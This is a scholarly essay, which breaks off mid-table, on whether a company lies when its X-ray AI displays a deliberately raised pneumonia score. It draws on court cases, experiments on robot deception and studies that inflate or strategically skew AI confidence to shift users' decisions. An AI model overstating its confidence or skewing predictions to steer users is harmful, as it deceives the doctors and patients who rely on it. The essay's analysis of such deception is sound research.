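In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case about a claim like this against Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the Commission's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose writing, and the model behind it had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing. That August, the Commission finalized a settlement that bars Workado from advertising how well such products work without competent and reliable evidence. The case concerned what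 the company said about the tool, so the Commission didn't have to decide whether Workado also asserted, each time the tool flagged an essay, that AI had written it.

The general claim may still commit a company to the individual scores. Green and Michel give the example of someone who said in October 2020 that if Joe Biden won the election, he would tackle the pandemic. She didn't assert that he would tackle it. But once he had won, she was committed to the claim that he would, and people could say she was mistaken if he didn't. Similarly, a company may assert that if its tool gives a patient a score of 87%, her chance of pneumonia is 87%. When the tool gives a patient that score, the company is committed to that figure for her without having asserted anything about her.

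The company seems best described as committed to an ordinary displayed score without having asserted it. This explains why a doctor can complain to the company about the number on her screen even though nobody there has thought about her patient. It also fits Marsili's definition of assertion, on which being committed to a claim isn't enough to have asserted it. It doesn't require the tool to relay an assertion from the company or make one on its behalf.

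On this description, whether the maker asserts a falsehood by printing 95% depends on what else it has said, and when. If its brochure says that the scores are calibrated probabilities, raising the 87% scores to 95% makes that claim false. But if the maker wrote the brochure a year earlier, it believed the claim then and wasn't lying. It would be lying if it gave the same brochure to a new hospital after the change. Hospitals that already had the brochure could complain that the maker hadn't withdrawn a claim it knew was no longer true.

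A general claim can also be too loose to rule out the altered number. Developers often summarise calibration by sorting patients into groups with similar scores and averaging the errors. With $n_k$ for the number of patients in group $k$, $s_k$ for their average score, $f_k$ for the fraction of them who have the disease, and $N$ for the total number of patients, the average error is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|s_k-f_k|$$

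Suppose the tool scores 10,000 patients, gives 1,000 of them a score of 87%, and is perfectly calibrated at every score. If the maker changes those 87% scores to 95%, the calibration error for that group rises from 0 to 8 percentage points, but the average across all patients rises only to 0.8 points. A claim in the maker's brochure that the average error is below 2 points would still be true.

A claim about accuracy would be even less affected. If the company counts the tool as right whenever a patient scored above 50% has pneumonia, the tool is right for 870 of these 1,000 patients whether it shows 87% or 95%. So a company could make only true claims about its tool in general and still show doctors a figure it knew to be wrong. If it asserted anything false, it did so through the scores.

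### Machine outputs as hearsay

US courts have had to consider whose assertion a machine's output is when applying the rule against hearsay. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. The rule defines a statement as a *person's* spoken or written assertion, or conduct that the person intended as an assertion. The committee that drafted the rule wrote in its notes that "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one".

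The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied this definition to a map in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Prosecutors had charged a man with illegally re-entering the United States, and he said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. An agent had recorded the location with a GPS device, and the prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a pin at those coordinates, north of the border. The court held that the satellite image wasn't hearsay because, like a photograph, it contained no assertion. The pin was more difficult because it did contain a claim about where the coordinates were. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand, but the court found that the program had placed it automatically, so no person had made the assertion.

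The court was therefore willing to say that a program made an assertion, which most of the philosophers discussed here would deny. But the outcome didn't depend on that, because the rule counts only assertions by people. The court also recognised that a machine might malfunction or that someone might tamper with it, but said the rules on authenticating evidence deal with those risks. Those rules require the party offering the evidence to show that it is what that party says it is. A defendant who suspected that someone had raised a score from 87% to 95% could challenge it under them.

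The altered number doesn't quite fit the contrast between a pin placed by hand and one placed by software. The software still determines which patients get 95%, but only because a person programmed it to replace one figure with another. Similarly, if someone at Google had programmed every pin to appear a mile north of its true position, that person would have made every pin wrong on purpose without placing any particular one. *Lizarraga-Tirado* doesn't settle whose assertion such a pin would be.

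New York's courts considered a closer relative of a confidence score in *People v. Wakefield*, a murder case. A program called TrueAllele had compared the defendant's DNA with mixtures of DNA from the crime scene. It reported its results as likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence $E$ would be if the defendant had contributed to a mixture, $H_1$, with how probable it would be if an unrelated person had, $H_2$:

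$$\frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The ratio for the cord used to strangle the victim was 5.88 billion. This is the factor by which the result should multiply the odds that the defendant's DNA was on the cord, like $L$ in the earlier formula for the X-ray tool. It isn't the probability that the DNA was there. If the odds were one to a million before the test, they would be 5,880 to one afterwards.

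The defendant argued that the program's source code was in effect a witness against him, and that he had a right to examine it. In 2019 an intermediate appeals court held that Mark Perlin, the program's creator, had made the statement, rather than the program itself. Perlin had testified at the trial, where the defence could question him. New York's highest court upheld the conviction in 2022 and also rejected the argument that the defendant had a right to confront the source code.

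The 2019 decision is better evidence that a maker can adopt a machine's output as its own claim than that a maker asserts something whenever its machine produces a number. Perlin presented and defended the results under oath, so by the end of the trial he was asserting them himself, whoever had asserted them before. The maker of the X-ray tool, by contrast, doesn't come to the hospital to defend each score.

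The law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts shouldn't have to treat a machine's output as either the programmer's assertion or a mere physical trace. In her view, the programmer usually doesn't make the claim, since designing a program is different from making a claim about a particular event. But a machine can mislead a jury through its design, ambiguous output, or faulty analysis, and these dangers resemble those of relying on a human witness. Roth therefore wanted ways to test a machine's credibility, such as giving the other side access to it before the trial. Courts could do this without first deciding who, if anyone, was making an assertion.

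A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, takes a similar approach. A party that offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness would have to show that the evidence met the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule isn't in force and, under the federal rulemaking timetable, couldn't take effect before December 2027. It would exempt simple scientific instruments, and the draft notes give thermometers as an example. The rule would presumably cover the X-ray tool because its reliability is harder to assess, not because its scores are assertions.

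### Estimates and disclaimers

In other cases the question is whether a company has stated a fact. *Patel v. Zillow* (2019) concerned a property website that shows automated estimates of home values, called "Zestimates". Some Illinois homeowners sued, saying their estimates were too low and were putting off buyers. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case, holding that Zestimates are opinions and that the Illinois laws on deceptive practices didn't make Zillow liable for them.

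A court might also treat a displayed score as an opinion, because it is an estimate, but people can assert opinions, sincerely or not. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about what companies tell investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But someone who states an opinion she doesn't hold misstates a fact, because she implies that she holds it. She may also mislead investors if she omits important facts about the opinion's basis.

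The homeowners complained that Zillow's estimates were poor, not that Zillow had secretly replaced its best estimate with another. If the reasoning in *Omnicare* applied to medical software, it would distinguish an honest 87% that proved inaccurate from a 95% that the maker didn't believe. The sincerity norm draws a similar distinction, but the court was interpreting a securities law, not giving a general account of honesty.

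In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court rejected a defamation claim over sentences written by ChatGPT. A journalist had asked the chatbot to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. One of the court's reasons was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, the chatbot had told the journalist that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he soon established that the accusation was false.

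The ruling is compatible with the view that a general warning lowers trust without removing commitment, because the court treated the warnings as one consideration among several and the journalist had unusually good reasons for doubt. By contrast, if a hospital bought an X-ray tool to help with diagnosis and the maker printed "AI can make mistakes" under a score of 95%, a reasonable doctor there could still think the maker was giving her its best estimate. Walters would have lost even if the output had been a statement of fact, because the court also ruled that he hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

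### Liability and assertion

These cases show that the same output can count as a statement for one legal purpose and not for another. Rule 801 requires that a person intended to assert something, while defamation law looks to how a reasonable reader would understand the words, whatever the company intended. Philosophers disagree about whether assertion depends on the speaker's intention or the audience's understanding, and the courts' use of different tests for evidence and defamation doesn't settle that disagreement.

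A company's liability also doesn't show that it asserted anything. A court could hold the maker of the X-ray tool liable for selling a defective or misleading product without finding that it had made a claim about any patient. Conversely, people can lie without being legally liable, for example when the lie harms nobody.

Court decisions are better evidence when they depend on how people understand an output. If judges and juries regularly found that reasonable doctors took a displayed score as the maker's word, that would suggest that Ludwig's condition about the audience was met. A decision that a score isn't hearsay is much weaker evidence of this. A judge could admit the X-ray tool's 95% as evidence because no person had stated it, even if another judge ordered the maker to compensate patients for having printed it.

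## How people take the number

On some theories, whether an utterance is an assertion depends partly on how an audience may reasonably understand it, so it matters how doctors understand "Pneumonia: 87%". Ludwig's account of proxy assertion requires the audience to accept the display as a way for the company to communicate. The court in *Walters* asked how a reasonable reader would understand a chatbot's sentences. Experiments can help answer both questions, although most of the relevant ones concern talking robots, weather forecasts and chatbots rather than scores like the X-ray tool's.

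### Calling a machine a liar

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, told participants about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and kept 333 after attention and comprehension checks. When the manager really was in her office, 92% said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

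In another version, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what Ken said was accidentally true. Even so, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people therefore seem willing to call a true statement a lie if the speaker believes it is false, even when the speaker is a machine.

However, the story tells participants that Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" she is in her office, so they didn't have to decide whether a robot can believe anything. Doctors get no such description of the X-ray classifier. Ken also answers a guest's question in a full sentence, which makes him much more like the chatbot than like a number beside an image.

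Other experiments suggest that people do attribute mental states to machines in stories about harm. In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants ascribed a guilty mind to an AI, a human and a group to the same degree. But the setting matters, since Kneer mentions a study in which people accepted a robot's painting as art but wouldn't say that the robot had wanted to make a painting.

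Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked about deception more broadly. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories:

- A robot carer tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago.
- A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest.
- A robot without feelings complains to a fellow worker that carrying a couch will leave it sore.

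Participants rated the cleaning robot's secret filming as the most deceptive, although the robot hadn't told the guest anything. People evidently can call a machine deceptive even when it has asserted nothing. If doctors called an altered score deceptive, that alone wouldn't show that they had taken the score as a claim.

Participants found the answer to Maria and the complaint of soreness roughly equally deceptive, but on the whole they approved only of the answer to Maria. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie, would we be okay with it?* (2024) reports that 58% thought that answer was justified. A chatbot that writes "I am 87% confident" when it has no confidence resembles the robot that complains of soreness, because both misdescribe themselves. A wrong score for a patient resembles the answer to Maria, because both misdescribe the world.

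Kneer now leads a European project on what people expect from conversations with AI. The project's summary, HERA's *NIHAI*, lists several experiments still in preparation that compare the norms of assertion for chatbots and humans. It also describes a 2025 paper by Kneer and Viehoff, who found that people hold AI and humans to different moral standards. Faced with hard trade-offs, participants were more likely to want an AI than a human to choose the fair option, even when another would do more good overall. The equal verdicts on the two Kens therefore may not extend to every norm of speech.

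### Whom people blame

Kneer's story doesn't mention the robot's makers, so participants may have blamed Ken because they had no one better to blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) offers some evidence against this explanation. In a comparison of 135 participants, adding a developer to the story didn't significantly change how much they blamed the AI or how far they thought it had caused the outcome. That study was about harm in general, though, and people might look for a developer to blame more readily when the harm comes from a false statement.

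When the robot secretly filmed the guest, many of Rosero and colleagues' participants held others responsible. The publisher's news item, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), reports that people usually blame third parties such as developers. Rosero and colleagues conclude only that people attribute at least the hidden filming more to the designers than to the robot.

Research on chatbots is also mixed. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) rated chatbots 2.53 on average for control over their actions and responsibility for the consequences, but 3.77 for abilities such as thinking, remembering and telling right from wrong. Their opinions on responsibility varied widely. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that people's views about who is responsible for ChatGPT's deceptive output depended on their education and on how often they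 thought they had encountered it.

People can also have motives for blaming a machine that have nothing to do with what it said. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that an AI is a convenient target because it doesn't suffer as a wrongly accused person would. A doctor who relied on a bad score to treat a patient might blame the software partly to protect herself. Kneer worries that if people blame machines for lying, they may let off the humans who use machines to deceive. Kneer and Stuart found signs of this in another experiment.

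The format of a study can also hide whom people blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) has mock jurors assess the fault of an AI's user, a victim, and a third party that combines the AI system with the company deploying it. Combining them makes sense for a lawsuit, since nobody can collect damages from software. But jurors who blamed the third party might be blaming the machine, the company or both.

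### What a percentage means to its readers

Readers need some idea of what a percentage means before they can take it as a claim. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Participants could choose rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. In the European cities, only between a fifth and a third did, and the most popular answer was rain for 30% of the time.

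Several people thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a young woman in Amsterdam thought the number showed how much rain would fall. Doctors could similarly misread "Pneumonia: 87%" as the share of the lung affected, the severity of the disease or the proportion of radiologists who would agree. A doctor who made either of the first two mistakes would take the diagnosis as settled, just as someone who thinks 30% means it will rain for 30% of the time is certain that it will rain.

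Doctors know more about diagnosis than pedestrians know about forecasting, and they would see the tool's scores every day. But people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (University of Washington, 2009) describes people still making the same mistakes about a 20% chance of rain. Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that the psychologist Susan Joslyn, whose team questioned 450 college students, said only about half the population knew what such a forecast meant.

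An explanation from the maker can spread the confusion it is meant to clear up. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote the Dutch weather institute, which told readers on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain. The institute also explained 30–70% as "possible" and "in some places", as though the number also measured how much of the area would get wet.

A statement can be an assertion even if its audience misunderstands it. A psychiatrist used to tell patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant that three to five in every ten patients had one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He had still made an assertion. Similarly, the maker of the X-ray tool could assert a frequency that half its readers misunderstood, provided a reasonable doctor could have understood it.

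People's actions may not reveal what they think a number means. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how likely rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for those who thought the number referred to days, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. These averages are so close that seeing who took an umbrella would hardly show who had understood the forecast. Likewise, a hospital that saw doctors prescribing more antibiotics at higher scores would learn little about what the doctors took the scores to mean.

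### Numbers and words

An AI's maker could use words such as "probably" instead of percentages. According to earlier research summarised in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), numbers are more precise, but even experts often misinterpret them, and people tend to find words more intuitive. But in one experiment the paper cites, showing participants an AI's numerical confidence improved their performance at answering questions and judging the sentiment of texts.

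Words have a precision problem of their own, because small changes can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that followed each of a long list of phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
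| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so the difference between "I'm sure it's" at 88% and "I am sure it's" at 84% may be a single response. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is harder to dismiss. Few speakers would expect it, and it makes a phrase difficult to check. A hospital can check whether 87% of patients marked 87% have pneumonia, but it can't check "fairly sure" without first deciding what frequency the phrase stands for.

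Researchers can estimate such a frequency by asking people. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had language models write up to 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and then had people rate how much confidence the versions conveyed. The ratings show how people typically read a phrase, but not whether they think somebody has vouched for the answer.

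### "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear"

If the word "I" makes people treat a chatbot as someone who is telling them something, first-person doubts should affect them differently from impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues tested both kinds on 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and three of the four groups had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on only four. For a random half of the questions, the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" for one group and "It's unclear, but it seems like" for another. The third group saw no expressions of doubt, and the fourth had no AI.

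| | No doubts | First-person doubts | Impersonal doubts | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Seemed human-like (1–5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 | – |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

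First-person expressions of doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and increased accuracy, compared with no expressions of doubt. Impersonal expressions had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People may pay more attention to a doubt when somebody seems to hold it.

The evidence for this is thin, though. When Kim and colleagues directly compared first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt, the only significant difference was in people's wish to use the system. Agreement fell more in the impersonal group, from 84.7% on plain answers to 70.9% on doubtful ones, than in the first-person group, where it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%. The first-person group also didn't find the AI any more human-like, which they might have done if "I" had made them think of it as a speaker.

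The phrases differ in meaning as well as grammar. "I'm not sure" describes whoever is answering, while "It's unclear" may suggest that medical science hasn't settled the question. A user who trusts the science but not the search engine has reason to react differently to them, even if she regards both as outputs of a device. An earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite came closer to changing only the grammar. It compared "I think" with "ShapeBot thinks" in an AI's advice, and found that the point of view affected how much people relied on the advice.

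### Confidence that readers infer

People also form an impression of a model's confidence when it gives no percentage. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from the now-old models GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read explanations of 40 answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to the answers.

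On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's own probability was higher for the correct one about 75% of the time with GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 78% with GPT-4o. People's estimates were higher for the correct one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information that people didn't get from the models' ordinary explanations.

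Readers rated an answer as more likely to be right when the phrase added to it was more confident ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). When the researchers selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate, presumably because most knew too little about the subject to find better ones.

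Long explanations also made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations made them no better at recognising correct answers. People were treating length as a sign of reliability, although making an explanation 115 words long instead of 34 doesn't assert that the answer is probably right. The phrase "I am sure" may work on them in the same way, so its effect on their confidence doesn't show that they took it as an assertion and believed it.

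### Loose talk and reliance

People call bathroom scales liars without thinking that a scale has claimed anything, and some of Kneer's participants might have used the word this way about the robot. Kneer has a partial answer. He reports that when participants in his work with Stuart could describe an AI as having "knowledge" in scare quotes instead of knowledge proper, most declined. But that choice was about knowledge, and someone might mean "knows" literally and "lies" loosely. In the versions of the hotel story where Ken's statement was false, about 10% more participants said that he lied than said that he intended to deceive the guest. They may have thought that he lied without caring whether the guest believed him, or they may just have had a looser idea of lying, and a yes-or-no question can't distinguish the two.

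The reliance experiments have a different limitation, because they don't show whether participants expected anyone to stand by the answers. A doctor can rely on the X-ray tool as she would on a fuel gauge, without taking anyone's word. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who never saw the AI's answers still gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time.

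### A test of the three displays

None of these studies tested whether people treat a displayed score as a claim. An experiment could do so by showing the same wrong number in different formats. Each participant would read about a hospital where software displays 95% for a certain kind of X-ray, but only 87% of patients with such X-rays have pneumonia. One group would see a dial with its needle at 95, another the label "Pneumonia: 95%", and another the sentence "I am 95% confident that this is pneumonia". That sentence also refers to somebody's confidence, so a fourth group should see "There is a 95% chance of pneumonia". The story would have to avoid describing the software with words like "thinks" and "knows".

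Half of each group would read that a fault had raised the number, and half that an employee had raised it on purpose. The fault version gives a way to measure how many people use "lie" loosely, because nobody in that story meant to mislead anyone. If 20% of participants said that someone or something had lied when a faulty dial showed 95%, at least that many were probably using the word loosely.

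Participants would then say whether anyone lied, with "misled doctors without lying" and "was wrong but did neither" among the choices. They would name the liar, if any, and divide the blame among the software, its maker, the hospital and the doctor. They should also say what they took the 95% to mean, given how people read weather forecasts, and whether the maker could fairly reply that it had never claimed the figure was right. If 50% of one group and 65% of another reported a lie, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four displays and two causes make eight groups, or about 1,360 people. At least some should be doctors, because doctors read the tool's scores.

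If participants accused the maker of lying about as often for the dial as for the label, they would probably be condemning the tampering rather than a false claim. A clearly higher rate for the label would be evidence that they took the label as a claim by the maker. If participants said the *software* had lied only in response to the first-person sentence, the word "I" would be affecting whom they regarded as the speaker, even if they blamed the maker equally in every format.

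## Whether showing an altered number is a lie

The maker's idea of printing 95% has a basis in a real experiment. Vodrahalli and colleagues suspected that people make poor use of calibrated percentages, so they looked for a way to change an AI's percentages to help people reach better answers. They don't recommend the method for practical use, and they accept that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user".

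### The original experiment

Participants answered sets of 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Depending on the set, they judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or how much a person in census data earned. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale, placing it closer to one end the more confident they were in that answer. They then saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" was really the average response of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

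People changed their response about half the time. Using these data, the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change her response, and another to predict by how much. They then used both networks to search for the change in the AI's confidence that should most improve people's final answers. With $A$ for the log odds that the AI originally gave to one of the two answers, the confidence on display becomes

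$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ leaves the confidence unchanged. Higher values push every number away from 50%, towards whichever answer the AI already favours. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta\approx1.04$, for example, 87% becomes 95%, but 51% becomes 75% and 49% becomes 25%. The best setting had a large $\beta$, which suggested to the researchers that people get little from advice below a certain level of confidence.

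The researchers then recruited 50 new participants for each set of questions and showed each person either the original or the raised confidence. Raised confidence led to more accurate final answers on nearly every set. In a repeat of the experiment with British participants, who judged only paintings and cities, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the raised numbers.

On their own, people in the first group had dated only 64% of the paintings correctly, whereas the advice was correct for 90% of them. The raised numbers probably helped because they made people defer more to advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. The researchers didn't test experts such as doctors, or check whether people adapt to raised numbers over time.

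### Later studies

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (later retitled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*), found that inflated confidence made an AI's advice less helpful. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its average confidence was 70%, but by only 7.2 points when its average confidence was 80%. Only 26% of the people who saw the inflated numbers noticed they were too high.

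In a second experiment, the researchers told participants when the AI was overconfident and let them practise with feedback. This time, 74% recognised that its confidence was inflated, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 points for people with a calibrated AI.

The two sets of results may be compatible. People in the later study could identify about 65% of the photographs without help, so they had little to gain by deferring more to an AI that was right 70% of the time. So whether printing 95% would help patients depends partly on how much more accurate the X-ray tool is than the doctors who use it.

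Any benefit might also wear off. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people guessed whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, and learned the answer after each guess. Those with an overconfident AI guessed correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% in the last ten. By then they did as well as people whose AI wasn't overconfident. Doctors rarely learn the final diagnosis so quickly, so they would take longer to discount the 95%. Once they did, the maker would have the same reason as before to raise the number again.

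Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, had a different reason for changing the numbers. They relied on prospect theory, an account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. The theory's formula for the probability that people perceive when they see $p$ is

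$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, the value the researchers used for Americans, a doctor who sees 87% treats it as about 75%, and one who sees 95% treats it as about 86%. By this reasoning, a maker that wanted doctors to act on a probability of 87% would print a number close to 95%.

Nizri and colleagues tested such corrections on 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and on 175 who decided whether to approve loans. People's decisions followed the corrected numbers more closely than calibrated ones, though people didn't report trusting them more. The researchers didn't measure whether the decisions were better. The formula also may not describe what people believe, since a doctor might be 87% sure that a patient has pneumonia but act as though the chance were 75%.

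A number can also be adjusted to its users without becoming less accurate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that calibration may not be enough when people know things that the AI doesn't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this with 703 people who guessed the colour of a card after seeing part of the pile. For one group, they adjusted the AI's percentages to match the observed frequencies at each level of people's confidence in their own guesses. People then made the best possible guess about two percentage points more often. An X-ray tool could similarly take the doctor's initial opinion into account. If it then showed 95% because patients like this one had pneumonia 95% of the time, that wouldn't be an altered number.

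Companies may also change their numbers for less admirable reasons than improving treatment. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) analyses how a provider could best skew its predictions to influence users while keeping its calibration error within a limit. A company that also sold CT scanners could use the same method to get doctors to order more scans.

### More likely false than true

Suppose the maker does use the display to assert something. On the standard definition, the maker lies if it believes the assertion is false. But the maker gives pneumonia a probability of 87%, so it neither fully believes nor fully disbelieves that the patient has pneumonia.

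Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* extends the definition to such cases. In his example, a political leader tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If the leader thinks this is 60% likely to be false, he is lying, though less insincerely than if he were certain it was false. If he thinks it is 75% likely to be true, he isn't lying, though his flat statement may mislead the journalist about how sure he is. Marsili concludes that liars must think their assertion more likely to be false than true. He rejects the looser condition that they don't believe it, because that would count people as liars when they have no idea whether what they say is true and don't care.

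If the display is a guarded diagnosis, the maker asserts that the patient has pneumonia and thinks this is much more likely to be true than false. By Marsili's condition, the maker isn't lying, whether the display shows 87% or 95%. If the display instead gives the probability of pneumonia, the maker asserts that this probability is 0.95. The maker believes that claim is false, so it is lying.

Marsili thinks a word like "probably" is usually a hedge but can also be part of the claim, in which case his condition applies to the claim about likelihood. A percentage that a company calculated from test data seems to fit the second use better than "probably" does in casual conversation.

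When a word like "certainly" only expresses confidence, a speaker can still exaggerate. Suppose a political leader is 75% sure that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. He overstates his confidence if he says "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction", and understates it if he says "Perhaps". Even if both words are equally far from what he thinks, "certainly" seems more insincere. Marsili thinks this is because it commits the speaker more strongly to the claim. Printing 95% instead of 87% is also an overstatement, but Marsili doesn't count every overstatement as a lie, and this one is fairly small.

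Low scores are again a problem if the display is a guarded diagnosis. If the maker used "Pneumonia: 4%" to assert that the patient has pneumonia, Marsili's condition would make this a lie even though the maker reported the score honestly. Marsili could answer that such a low number is too weak to assert the diagnosis, since he says the same about "perhaps". But then the maker would assert nothing by showing a low score, so raising 4% to 10% couldn't be a lie either.

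Exact numbers raise a different problem if the display gives a frequency. Suppose the maker's only evidence is that 870 of 1,000 patients with this score had pneumonia. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so there is only about a 36% chance that the true frequency rounds to 87%. If showing 87% meant asserting that it does, the maker would think its own honest figure was probably false. This is another reason to read the number loosely, perhaps as within two points of 87%. The maker still would not believe a displayed 95% on any reasonably loose reading, because 95% is more than seven standard errors from 87%.

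In *Lying*, Marsili rejects a rival account on which people lie only if they say something they *know* to be false. The two accounts agree about a hospital where the maker has tested the tool. In an untested hospital, the maker might think 95% is probably too high without knowing that it is. On the rival account, printing 95% there wouldn't be a lie.

Some philosophers treat lying as a matter of degree. Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, measures how much of a lie something is by subtracting how strongly the speaker believes it from how strongly she asserts it. If "Pneumonia: 95%" asserts pneumonia with a strength of 0.95, the maker, who is 87% sure, tells a lie of degree 0.08. But if a flat assertion has a strength of 1, a doctor who is also 87% sure and says "It's pneumonia" tells a lie of degree 0.13. It would be odd if her ordinary remark were more of a lie than the altered number, so flat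 assertions would need a lower strength. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, call it partial lying when someone, in order to deceive, asserts what they partially believe to be false. That might cover even a guarded diagnosis, because the maker thinks there is a 13% chance that the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

### Leaving the hearer worse off

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, starts from the harm that lies do. People need accurate credences to get what they want, and liars expect to make those credences less accurate. Krauss therefore proposes that someone lies only if they expect a hearer who trusts them to end up with a less accurate credence in what they assert.

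Krauss offers this as an improvement on Marsili's condition. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and her hearer has a credence of 0.5. She asserts the claim without qualification, and the hearer's credence rises to 0.8, far above what the speaker thinks is justified. On Marsili's condition she can't be lying, because she thinks the claim is slightly more likely to be true than false. Krauss thinks she is to blame in exactly the way liars are.

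Now suppose a doctor gives pneumonia a 50% chance before she looks at the display, and then adopts whatever percentage it shows. By the maker's estimate of 87%, her expected penalty under the Brier score is:

| The doctor's credence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50, before she sees a score | 0.25 |
| 0.95, after she sees the altered score | 0.1195 |
| 0.87, after she sees the calibrated score | 0.1131 |

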